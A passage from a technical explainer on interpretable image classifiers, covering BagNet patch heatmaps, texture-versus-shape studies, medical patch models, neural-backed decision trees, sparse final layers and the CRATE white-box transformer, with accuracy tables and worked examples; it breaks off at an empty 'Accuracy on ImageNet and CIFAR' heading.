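Like a BagNet, ResNet-50 ends with an average and a linear layer, so its score is also a sum over positions. But the features at each position can depend on the whole image, so a high value in the top left corner doesn't show that the evidence is in that corner. In a BagNet it does, because each patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch.

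### Why the heatmap is exact

Suppose that a photograph consists of just four patches that don't overlap, and that a BagNet gives them these scores:

| Patch | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Contribution to the lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (an ear) | 6 | 2 | +1 |
| Top right (sky) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (fur) | 3 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Bottom right (grass) | −1 | −2 | +0.25 |
| Whole image (average) | 2 | 1 | +1 |

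The four scores for "dog", arranged in a 2×2 grid, form the heatmap for that class. They add up to 8, and dividing by 4 gives the image's "dog" score of 2.

The heatmap also shows how changing a patch would affect the class scores. Covering the ear with a plain square that scores 0 for both classes lowers "dog" by 6/4 = 1.5 points and "cat" by 2/4 = 0.5, so both end up at 0.5. Readers can calculate this from the table without running the network again, because the other three patches keep their scores. In an ordinary network, covering the ear could also change the features at the fur's position. Heatmaps for ordinary networks are therefore estimates, and different methods produce different estimates.

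A BagNet's class scores break down exactly into evidence from patches, but its probabilities don't, because the softmax isn't additive. The breakdown also doesn't extend to individual pixels. Away from the edges of the image, each pixel lies in at least 16 of BagNet-33's overlapping patches, and the heatmap doesn't show which pixels within a patch mattered.

Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the model adds up evidence from each patch regardless of whether the picture also shows a frame and a saddle.

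### Accuracy and speed

Brendel and Bethge reported only top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports slightly lower figures for the same designs and adds one for BagNet-9. Xiang and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy for BagNet-17.

| Model | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5, Brendel and Bethge | Top-5, Geirhos and colleagues | Top-1, Xiang and colleagues |
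|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | – | 70.0% | – |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 56.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% | – |
| ResNet-50 | all of it | – | 92.9% | 76.1% |

BagNet-17 has about the same top-1 accuracy as AlexNet with its standard weights. BagNet-33 is 5 to 7 points below ResNet-50 in top-5 accuracy. BagNet-9, whose patches contain only 81 pixels each, comes within five points of the 74.5% that the best Fisher vectors reached on the 2010 competition images.

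BagNet-17's top-1 accuracy is 19.6 percentage points below ResNet-50's 76.1%. Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-50 to 80.4% with a newer training recipe, but 76.1% is the fairer comparison because Brendel and Bethge used the standard training script of the time.

Much of the gap comes from having to separate a thousand classes. Xiang and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. BagNet-17 reached 95.9% and ResNet-50 99.6%, a gap of 3.7 points. A small patch is enough to tell a golf ball from a church, but probably not to tell two similar breeds of dog apart.

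On CIFAR-10, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 reached 76.4%, 85.4% and 91.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 192 pixels wide because BagNets did badly on small ones. A patch 33 pixels wide therefore covers only about 5.5 pixels of the original image's width, plus a few more because enlarging blends neighbouring pixels. These BagNets were pretrained on ImageNet, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable with those of models trained only on CIFAR-10.

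BagNets are slower than ResNet-50 when they process many images at once. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for all three BagNets and 570 for ResNet-50. A BagNet shrinks its feature maps less, so it has more positions to process. Xiang and colleagues found almost no difference on single images, which took 12.1 milliseconds with BagNet-17 and 11.8 with ResNet-50.

### Which patches count most

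Because the patch scores are exact, a researcher can search a dataset for the patches with the most evidence for a class. Brendel and Bethge did this with the ImageNet validation images and found several shortcuts. BagNets recognise a tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise book jackets by the text on them, so text on T-shirts and websites also counts as evidence for a book jacket. The strongest patches for "groom" show where a suit meets a neck.

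The heatmaps can also explain individual mistakes. BagNet-33 labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of green cucumber pieces looked like the edge of an apple. An ordinary network, VGG-16, also misclassified this photograph.

The exact size of the patch scores matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and for some thresholds top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 points. The model can therefore work almost as a simple vote among patches. BagNets with smaller patches depend more on a few strong scores. When Xiang and colleagues limited every score to between 0 and 5 on ImageNette, accuracy fell by about 3 points for BagNet-33 and almost 19 for BagNet-9.

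BagNets are transparent only in how they combine evidence from patches, which is all that Brendel and Bethge say they mean by "interpretability". Each patch's score comes from a deep stack of learned layers, so how the network calculates it is as obscure as anything in ResNet-50. A person could average BagNet-17's 676 scores for one class in about eleven minutes at one per second, but couldn't realistically calculate the scores themselves. When the heatmap highlights fingers in a photo of a tench, the viewer recognises them as fingers, but the network might be responding to their colour, their outline or something less obvious in the same few pixels.

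### Tests on ordinary networks

A model that ignores how an image's parts are arranged comes close to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, so ordinary networks may also ignore much of that arrangement. Brendel and Bethge tested this idea in several ways, often with VGG-16.

The BagNet paper first compared the class scores of VGG-16 with those of BagNets. The correlation was 0.70 for patches 9 pixels wide, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. The paper treated this as only a first hint that the models work similarly, since two models can give similar scores for different reasons.

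Next they gave VGG-16 scrambled images. An algorithm generated a new version of each photograph that kept the statistics of its local features but rearranged the features, so a dog might become a jumble of fur, ears and grass. People find many of these images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the algorithm matches the average correlations between a network's own features, which gives that kind of network an advantage. The same procedure doesn't work for ResNets, for reasons that aren't fully understood.

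The third test avoids this problem. It covers several separate squares of an image with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If the network simply adds up evidence, then

drop in score with all squares covered = sum of the drops with each square covered alone

Suppose that covering either eye of a cat lowers the score for "cat" by 2. If covering both lowers it by 4, the network is adding the two pieces of evidence, but if the score drops by 7, the eyes interact, perhaps because either one is nearly enough by itself. In a BagNet, the drop from covering two areas together always equals the sum of their separate drops if the areas are further apart than the width of a patch.

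Brendel and Bethge masked patches covering about a quarter of each image. They then measured how closely the effect of masking all the patches together correlated with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, so it behaved much like a BagNet. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNets.

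Finally, they used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of images to hide from other networks. When BagNet-17 chose the 100 most important 8×8 squares to hide, about 13% of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. With the best of four standard heatmap methods, all of which had full access to ResNet-50, it fell only to 0.38. For VGG-16, the two results were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.16. The networks therefore seem to use many of the same regions, although they may combine them differently.

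### Texture or local shape

Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks use a strategy at least partly similar to a BagNet's, and that progress since the visual-word classifiers came mostly from finer tuning. The evidence of this similarity is good for VGG-16 but weaker for ResNets, in which distant parts of the image interact more.

Geirhos and colleagues supported a related claim with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

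They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removed most of the useful texture but usually preserved the overall shapes. For the table, they trained and tested each model on the same kind of image.

| Model | Top-5 on ImageNet | Top-5 on repainted ImageNet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 13.9 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 |
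| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 51.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 60.0 |

The gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 grew from 6.5 to 30.1 points. BagNets therefore do well on ImageNet largely because its photographs contain many informative local details. ResNet-50 can use larger structures when necessary. After training on the repainted images, it classified 81% of the mixed pictures by shape. *Shape or Texture (2021)* estimates how many units in each design encode shape, and suggests that wider receptive fields may add such units.

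*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticised the mixed pictures. The borrowed "texture" often included pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, which made it a stronger signal than the shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured what share of its original accuracy each model kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces.

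| Change to the image | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% | – | – | – |
| Pieces of a 3×3 grid shuffled | 83% | – | – | – |
| Pieces of a 6×6 grid shuffled | 28% | 62% | 65% | 76% |

Smoothing hurt ResNet-50's performance far less than it should have if the network relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. This conclusion conflicts more with the word "texture" than with Brendel and Bethge's account. ResNet-50 still performs well when pieces about 75 pixels wide are shuffled, so it depends only moderately on their arrangement. The BagNet heatmaps had also highlighted eyes, legs and beaks.

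How newer networks work is less clear. ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, tolerates shuffled 37-pixel pieces much better than the older ResNet-50, but so do people, who certainly use whole shapes in normal pictures. The test shows what a model can do without larger structures, not how much it uses them when they are present. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and modern training may just make networks less sensitive to these edges. Other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape. Networks trained on images together with text came closest to the human results.

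### Medical images

Small patches suit some medical images because a disease may show up as a few tiny spots, and a doctor wants to know where they are. An early test, *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI? (2019)*, applied the BagNet design to brain scans. Accuracy for sex varied only between 80.9% and 84.0% across receptive fields from 9 to 177 pixels. The average error for age varied more, between 3.86 and 5.53 years.

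Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used a sparse BagNet to detect early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. It splits the image into overlapping 33-pixel patches, like BagNet-33, but training adds an L1 penalty on the heatmap:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ |A|

where the sum covers every patch score A for every class. The penalty pushes the scores of uninformative patches towards zero, so that a doctor has only a few highlighted places to check.

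The model labelled 90.6% of the test images correctly, which Djoumessi and colleagues describe as comparable to an ordinary ResNet-50. Labelling every image healthy would have scored 73.6%. The model missed 29% of the diseased eyes, many of which presumably had only mild signs. In 65 images marked by eye doctors, 96% of the regions it highlighted contained a lesion. Six ophthalmologists also graded images with and without the system, and Djoumessi and colleagues report improvements of 17.5% in accuracy on mild cases and about 25% in speed. Three of the six co-wrote the paper, so an independent repeat would be useful.

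*This actually looks like that (2024)* describes Proto-BagNet, which compares 33-pixel patches with ten learned example patches and performs comparably to ResNet-50 at finding deposits under the retina. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection (2025)* adds a transformer to a BagNet to use relationships between distant parts of the retina. This weakens BagNet's original guarantee, because the score at one place can then depend on pixels elsewhere.

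*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest measurement of how much accuracy a model loses by scoring patches separately. Its model cuts a 512×512 chest X-ray into 64 non-overlapping squares, each 64 pixels wide, runs the same EfficientNetV2-S network on every square and averages the scores. Each part of the X-ray therefore has exactly one score. The paper compares this model with an EfficientNetV2-S that received the whole image, using the same training data and procedure.

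Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with a condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They also trained both models on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012.

| Test | MedicalPatchNet | Whole-image network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, AUROC over 10 labels | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.001 |
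| X-rays, AUROC over all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.009 |
| Photographs, AUROC | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.015 |
| Photographs, F1 score | 0.717 | 0.831 | 0.114 |

The X-ray averages include one large loss, for pneumonia, where the AUROC was 0.815 with 64-pixel squares and 0.906 with 256-pixel squares. Diagnosing it therefore seems to need a wider view. Wienholt and colleagues also expect problems with conditions such as pulmonary congestion, which often shows up as an enlarged heart together with changes in both lungs. On photographs, the patch model found 64% of the objects present, compared with 81% for the whole-image network. Training both models more than three times as long didn't narrow this gap.

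In 48.5% of cases, the highest point of MedicalPatchNet's heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had marked. The figure was 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method for ordinary networks, and 81.4% for a radiologist. A heatmap can score low and still accurately show what the model used. In one X-ray, MedicalPatchNet wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and its heatmap traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The heatmap correctly showed that the model had used the tube as a shortcut.

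## Neural-backed decision trees and other readable final stages

Some models make only the network's last step readable, for example as a decision tree or a short list of features. Unlike BagNets, they don't limit how much of the image the network can use at once.

AIhub's introductory post *Making Decision Trees Accurate Again* (2020) reports that ordinary decision trees are up to 40 percentage points less accurate than neural networks on image datasets. In *NBDT* (2020), Wan, Dunlap and colleagues closed almost all of this gap with a neural-backed decision tree, which they built from a trained network's last layer.

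### Turning the last layer into a tree

The last layer of a network such as ResNet-18 has one list of weights per class, and each class score is the inner product of that list with the backbone's features. Wan and colleagues make each list a leaf. They scale the lists to equal length, and a clustering algorithm joins the most similar classes, then the most similar groups, until a single root connects everything. Each inner node i then gets the average of the weight lists below it:

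nᵢ = (1/|L(i)|) Σₖ wₖ

where L(i) is the set of leaves under node i and the sum runs over those leaves. To route an image, the program computes the inner product of its features with the vector of each child, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities.

Suppose that a network has four classes and its backbone describes an image with only two features. The weights are (4, 0) for "cat", (3, 0.5) for "dog", (0.5, 5) for "ship" and (−2, 3.5) for "truck". Cat and dog point in nearly the same direction, so they join first, and ship and truck join next. The animal node gets the vector (3.5, 0.25) and the vehicle node gets (−0.75, 4.25). For an image with the features (1, 1), each score is just the sum of the two weights:

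| Node | Choice | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | animal or vehicle | 3.75 and 3.5 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| Animal | cat or dog | 4 and 3.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Vehicle | ship or truck | 5.5 and 1.5 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

Hard routing follows the larger probability at each node, so it goes to "animal" and then to "cat". Soft routing multiplies the probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the highest product. "Cat" gets 0.56 × 0.62 = 0.35 and "ship" gets 0.44 × 0.98 = 0.43, so the label is "ship", which the original last layer would also have chosen. Soft routing can therefore recover from an early mistake if the probabilities at that node were close.

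Soft routing is usually more accurate than hard routing. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, soft routing reached 77.09% and hard routing 74.29%. But as with Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, following one path isn't enough to see why its leaf scored highest.

The tree also adds no information about the image. An average of inner products equals the inner product with the average, so a node's score is the average of the class scores below it. Wan and colleagues' program computes the whole tree from the network's ordinary class scores.

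### Retraining the network for the tree

Ordinary training separates the classes from each other but doesn't teach the network to separate groups of classes. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second term, the tree supervision loss:

loss = β · CE(ordinary prediction, label) + ω · CE(tree prediction, label)

where CE is the cross-entropy and the tree prediction consists of the path probabilities from soft routing. During training, β shrinks and ω grows from zero, because the hierarchy means little while the class weights are still nearly random.

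Without the extra term, the tree that Wan and colleagues built from a ResNet-18 nearly matched the network on CIFAR-10, where soft routing reached 94.38% against the network's 94.97%. It fell much further behind on datasets with more classes, reaching 61.93% on CIFAR-100, 14 points below the network, and 45.51% on Tiny-ImageNet, almost 19 points below. Turning an existing network with many classes into a tree without retraining it therefore lowers accuracy.

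### Accuracy beside the original networks

Wan and colleagues claim in their abstract that these trees match or outperform modern networks, and they specify in their conclusion that "match" means within 0.15% and "outperform" means by over 1%. For some networks, they also tested the retrained network with its normal last layer. The gaps below are the network's accuracy minus the tree's, so a negative number means the tree did better.

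| Dataset | Network | Original network | Tree, soft routing | Gap to original | Gap to retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 0.15 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% | 0.07 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | −1.17 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | −0.88 | −0.10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | −0.10 | 2.32 |
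| Tiny-ImageNet | Wide ResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.76% | 61.26% | −0.50 | – |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | 0.63 | – |

The improvement of over 1% is a single result, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and nearly all of it comes from the retraining. The retrained network reaches 76.96% with its normal last layer, so the tree itself adds 0.13 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the tree appears to cost nothing, but only because the comparison is with the network before retraining. The new loss raised ResNet-18 to 66.55%, and reading the same network as a tree gives up 2.32 of those points. (An appendix gives the tree's accuracy as 63.77% instead of 64.23%. With that figure, it would be 0.36 points below even the original network.)

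Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the ImageNet models from scratch with the new loss. They couldn't reproduce the published accuracy of the wide ResNet, so they fine-tuned someone else's trained copy instead. The wide ResNet's trees therefore had more training than the baseline, which may explain part of their small gains.

On ImageNet, the more accurate tree scores 0.63 points below its network, which is outside the 0.15% margin. The ResNet-18 tree scores higher than its network, but 60.76% is low for a ResNet-18, which reached 69.8% in the comparison with scattering networks.

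Wan and colleagues list these results for earlier combinations of trees and networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive neural tree | 93.28% | – | – | – |
| Explainable observer-classifier | 93.12% | – | – | 60.77% |
| Deep neural decision forest | 94.32% | 67.18% | 44.56% | – |
| Network of experts | – | 76.24% | – | 61.29% |
| Neural-backed tree, best network | 97.55% | 82.97% | 67.72% | 76.60% |

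The neural-backed tree's 15-point lead over the network of experts on ImageNet comes mostly from using EfficientNet as its backbone instead of AlexNet. With ResNet-18, the tree is about as accurate as the network of experts. The comparison with the observer-classifier is more informative, because that model started from a ResNet-152 with 78.31% accuracy and lost 17.5 points.

### What an inner node means

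A path such as "animal, mammal, cat" is readable only because the nodes have names. Wan and colleagues take the names from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, by looking up the most specific term that covers all the classes below a node. For a node above "cat" and "dog", this gives "mammal". The procedure uses no images, so the name describes the classes below the node and not necessarily what the network responds to.

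One of the resulting choices is "placental" or "vertebrate". Placental mammals are vertebrates, so the node can't be deciding between those two categories. The network's accuracy also affects how the tree groups classes. A wide ResNet's tree put all the CIFAR-10 animals on one side, while a less accurate ResNet's tree grouped frogs and cats with aeroplanes. *HCL-FF* (2026), which reuses the clustering procedure, notes that classifiers more easily confuse classes that merge early. Similarity to the classifier describes the tree better than the WordNet names do.

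To check whether a node's name fits, Wan and colleagues send it images of classes absent from the training data. If the node separates animals from vehicles, an elephant should go to the animal side even though CIFAR-10 has no elephants. What the node learned carries over to new animals and vehicles. On 71 unseen classes from Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-18 tree sent 74.79% of images to the correct side, while an ordinary ResNet-18 chose a class on the correct side for 66.08%.

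But the test can't show whether the tree recognises the animal or its surroundings, since animals and vehicles tend to appear in different places. When Wan and colleagues tried photographs of seashores, the tree assigned 88% of them to "ship" and similar classes, which they attribute to the water. The tree had to choose some class, but such a consistent choice suggests that it identifies vehicles partly by a blue background. A stricter test would use images of animals on open water and ships on grass.

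Using groups with an agreed meaning lowers accuracy. A tree that used WordNet's hierarchy reached 74.08% on CIFAR-100 and 60.26% on Tiny-ImageNet, three to four points less than the clustered tree. Even in the WordNet tree, people chose the groups but did not choose the visual evidence for them.

### Three surveys

Wan and colleagues tested the explanations on people, always with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The tree for CIFAR-10 has only nine inner nodes, whereas a binary tree for ImageNet has 999.

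In the first survey, participants saw explanations for three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to find the mistake without seeing the final label. One version showed the tree's decisions with their probabilities, and another showed saliency maps (heatmaps of influential pixels) with class probabilities. Participants found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

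Random guessing would have found about 200, so the tree's 39.5% is only six points above chance. The ratio between the tree's score and the saliency maps' score looks impressive because the saliency maps did much worse than guessing. About 37% of the tree's errors happen at the last choice, which the survey hid, so those errors were impossible to detect. Someone who spotted all the other errors and guessed on these would still have scored about 75%.

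The second survey used CIFAR-10 images shrunk fourfold, which people labelled correctly only 27.2% of the time. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its decision path and one from the ordinary network with a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the other 40%. Participants' accuracy rose to 42.5%. Of the 600 responses, 52% agreed with the tree and 28% with the network.

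Wan and colleagues interpret this as increased trust. It may equally show that people find a path of plausible words persuasive, because the tree was no more reliable than the network it was compared with.

The third survey asked people which of two "experts" they trusted, using only images on which both models gave the same label. Of the 374 respondents who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree. On misclassified images, the share rose to 73.5%. Because the preference was stronger when both models were wrong, it is weak evidence that the explanation helps people decide when to trust a prediction.

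### Trees with named concepts

A researcher who doubts the names of the nodes can start with named concepts instead. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) used over 60,000 images labelled for colours, materials, objects and parts. They trained a separate linear classifier to detect each of about 200 concepts from the internal values of a frozen ResNet-50, and discarded detectors with less than 75% accuracy. An ordinary decision tree then used the yes-or-no outputs of the remaining detectors.

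The tree classifies an image by checking for features such as a wheel (then "car"), or an eyebrow but no wheel (then "person"). With at most five checks, it reached 91.3% agreement with the network's predictions, not the true labels, on a set with four classes: flower, dog, car and person. Classes this different make an easy test. The detectors in the best layer averaged 84.4%, so a check for a wheel depends on a detector that can be wrong.

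Post-hoc concept bottleneck models convert any network's features into weights on named concepts, reportedly with little loss of performance. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* confirmed most of the original results but couldn't sufficiently reproduce the claim about performance.

### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the linear last layer and removed most of its weights. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a new layer with a mixture of the L1 penalty and a squared one:

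λ [α Σ|w| + ½(1 − α) Σw²]

The squared part makes the choice among similar features less arbitrary. On ImageNet, the new layer used 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features for each class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Online workers saw pictures representing five of the features for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right in 63.0% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The sparse layer's gain over chance is much clearer than the gain in the tree survey.

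The features are harder to read. Wong and colleagues note that pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to interpret, so most of their examples come from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. That network's accuracy was only 61.23% before they made its last layer sparse, almost 13 points below the standard network's.

A frozen ResNet-50 limited to five features per class reaches only 58.0% accuracy with Wong and colleagues' method, according to *QPM* (2025), compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. *QPM*'s own model selects 50 features shared by all classes, assigns five to each class with a weight of 1, and then fine-tunes the backbone to suit this assignment. This raises accuracy to 74.2%, and a successor, *CHiQPM* (2025), reaches 75.3%. Each class score is then a sum of five numbers, but *QPM* says that single features probably still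 respond to several unrelated things.

### A readable layer on a foundation model

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applied the same kind of layer to DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general-purpose features from images without labels. The researchers left DINOv2 frozen and trained a small neural network to convert its output for each patch into new features. The model averages these over the image and again uses five of 50 features per class. Two similar blackbirds share four features and differ in one that responds to the beak.

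On photographs of 200 bird species, the readable model reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. On car models, the figures were 94.0% and 91.7%. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their linear classifier did worse than the one in the original DINOv2 paper, which used output from several layers, so the readable model might not beat a stronger baseline. They report no results on MNIST, CIFAR or ImageNet.

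In the heatmaps, 95% of the activation falls on or right beside the bird. But DINOv2's attention has already mixed information between patches, so these heatmaps, unlike a BagNet's, don't guarantee where the evidence lies.

### Why the raw-pixel question remains open

Wan and colleagues trained an ordinary decision tree on ResNet-18's features, without using their own method, and it reached 93.97% on CIFAR-10, one point below the network. Even a random forest reaches only about 50% on raw pixels, so the 44-point difference comes from the backbone's features rather than from a better way of growing trees.

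In ResNet-50, the last layer accounts for about 2 million of the 3.8 billion multiply-adds, or 0.05% of the calculation. Replacing it with a readable tree or short list reduces accuracy only slightly, often by less than two percentage points. The backbone remains as unreadable as before, even when a method retrains it.

*FaCT* (2025) moves the readable step further into the network by inserting sparse layers of concepts at early, middle or late stages. It uses B-cos networks, whose design makes it easier to trace an output back to the input, and reports an accuracy drop of less than 3% on ImageNet. People still have to look at the images that activate each concept to work out what it represents, and the layers that compute the concepts from pixels are learned.

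## White-box transformers derived from a compression objective

Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to explain the backbone itself rather than replace the last layer. The group starts with a formula that scores how well a set of features is organised, then derives each layer of a network as a step that should improve the score. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) used this method to build CRATE, a network that looks much like a vision transformer and that they describe as "fully mathematically interpretable". Scattering transforms also have a reason for every operation, but a formula fixes their filters, whereas CRATE learns its weights from labelled images.

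### Counting the bits that features need

The score comes from data compression. Suppose that a network turns each of m images into a list of n numbers, and that someone wants to store these lists with a typical error of at most ε. The coding rate estimates how many bits each image needs:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (n/mε²) ZZᵀ)

where Z is a table with one column per image, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, which measures volume. Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, explain the formula as packing small balls of radius ε into the space that the features occupy. If the features are spread out, more balls fit, and it takes more bits to say which ball a feature is in.

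Good features should take up a lot of space overall but little space within each class. The rate reduction measures this:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (mⱼ/m) R(Zⱼ)

where Zⱼ holds the features of the mⱼ images in class j.

For example, take two cats and two dogs, each described by two numbers, with ε = 0.5. If both cats are at (1, 0) and both dogs at (0, 1), ZZᵀ has 2s on its diagonal and n/(mε²) is 2. The determinant is 5 × 5 = 25, so the coding rate is ½ log₂ 25 = 2.32 bits. For either class alone, the determinant is 9 × 1 = 9, which gives 1.58 bits.

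| Cats | Dogs | All images | Within classes | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

Only the first arrangement separates the classes, and only it has a positive score. The features must be compared at a fixed scale, because multiplying every feature by ten would raise the score without separating the classes any better.

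With more than two dimensions, the score also rises when a class's features fill several dimensions that other classes don't use. Ordinary training tends to squeeze each class into a single direction. On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues' objective produced features that spanned more than ten dimensions per class.

### ReduNet builds its layers without backpropagation

Chan and colleagues built a network in which each layer is one step of gradient ascent on the score, ΔR. For each layer, they compute how to move the training features to raise ΔR fastest, move them a small step in that direction and rescale them.

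A layer raises the overall rate by multiplying each feature list by a matrix that favours directions in which the features vary little. It lowers the rate within a class by subtracting the result of a similar matrix for that class, which mostly removes whatever doesn't fit the class's main directions. A formula gives both matrices from the training features and their labels, so a program can build the network from front to back without backpropagation. The matrices become multi-channel convolutions if the classifier must also ignore shifts.

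ReduNet is more transparent than CRATE in one respect, because every weight has a derivation, as in PixelHop. Its results were modest. Chan and colleagues describe their experiments, which include tests on shifted and rotated MNIST digits, as preliminary. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, describes tests on "basic data sets". In a longer version of the CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues concede that direct implementations of ReduNet had not been competitive on real-world data at scale.

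### The two steps in a CRATE layer

CRATE applies the idea to the patches of one image instead of a collection of images. It turns each patch into a token, a list of d numbers. The groups are no longer classes but K subspaces, each a small set of directions stored in a matrix Uₖ. The objective is to maximise

R(Z) − Σₖ R(UₖᵀZ) − λ‖Z‖₀

where Z now holds the tokens and ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries that aren't zero. The tokens should be spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and mostly zeros.

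The first step in each layer is meant to reduce the middle term, the coding rate within the subspaces. An exact gradient step would have to invert a large matrix for every subspace. Yu and colleagues approximate it with

A(Z) = Σₖ Uₖ (UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

and the layer adds A(Z) to the tokens. This is almost the attention of an ordinary transformer, except that an ordinary transformer uses three separate learned matrices to decide what to compare and what to mix, while CRATE uses Uₖ for all three.

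Suppose a subspace has one direction, and two patches have the values 2 and 1 along it. Multiplying the first patch's value by each of the two values gives 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The first patch's attention output is therefore 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.88. The same calculation gives 1.73 for the second patch. The outputs are much closer together than the original values, which is the intuition behind calling attention a form of compression.

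The second step makes the tokens sparse. Like the 2019 scattering network, it describes each token with a few patterns from a learned dictionary D, but it takes only a single step towards the solution:

Z′ = max(0, Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where Z is the output of the attention step and η is the step size. If D is the identity matrix, the middle part vanishes. With ηλ = 0.2, a token (0.9, 0.1, −0.4) then becomes (0.7, 0, 0).

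Neither step is designed to raise R(Z), the overall spread. Yu and colleagues instead assume that the patterns in D are nearly perpendicular, in which case the sparse step leaves the spread about the same.

Backpropagation from labels still sets each layer's own Uₖ and D, as well as the final linear classifier. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy and doesn't include the compression objective.

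The model that Yu and colleagues trained also departs from the derivation. Hu, Zou and Xu point out in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) that it replaces the leftmost Uₖ in the attention formula with an unrelated learned matrix. This raises accuracy, but in their view it "sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

### Accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR

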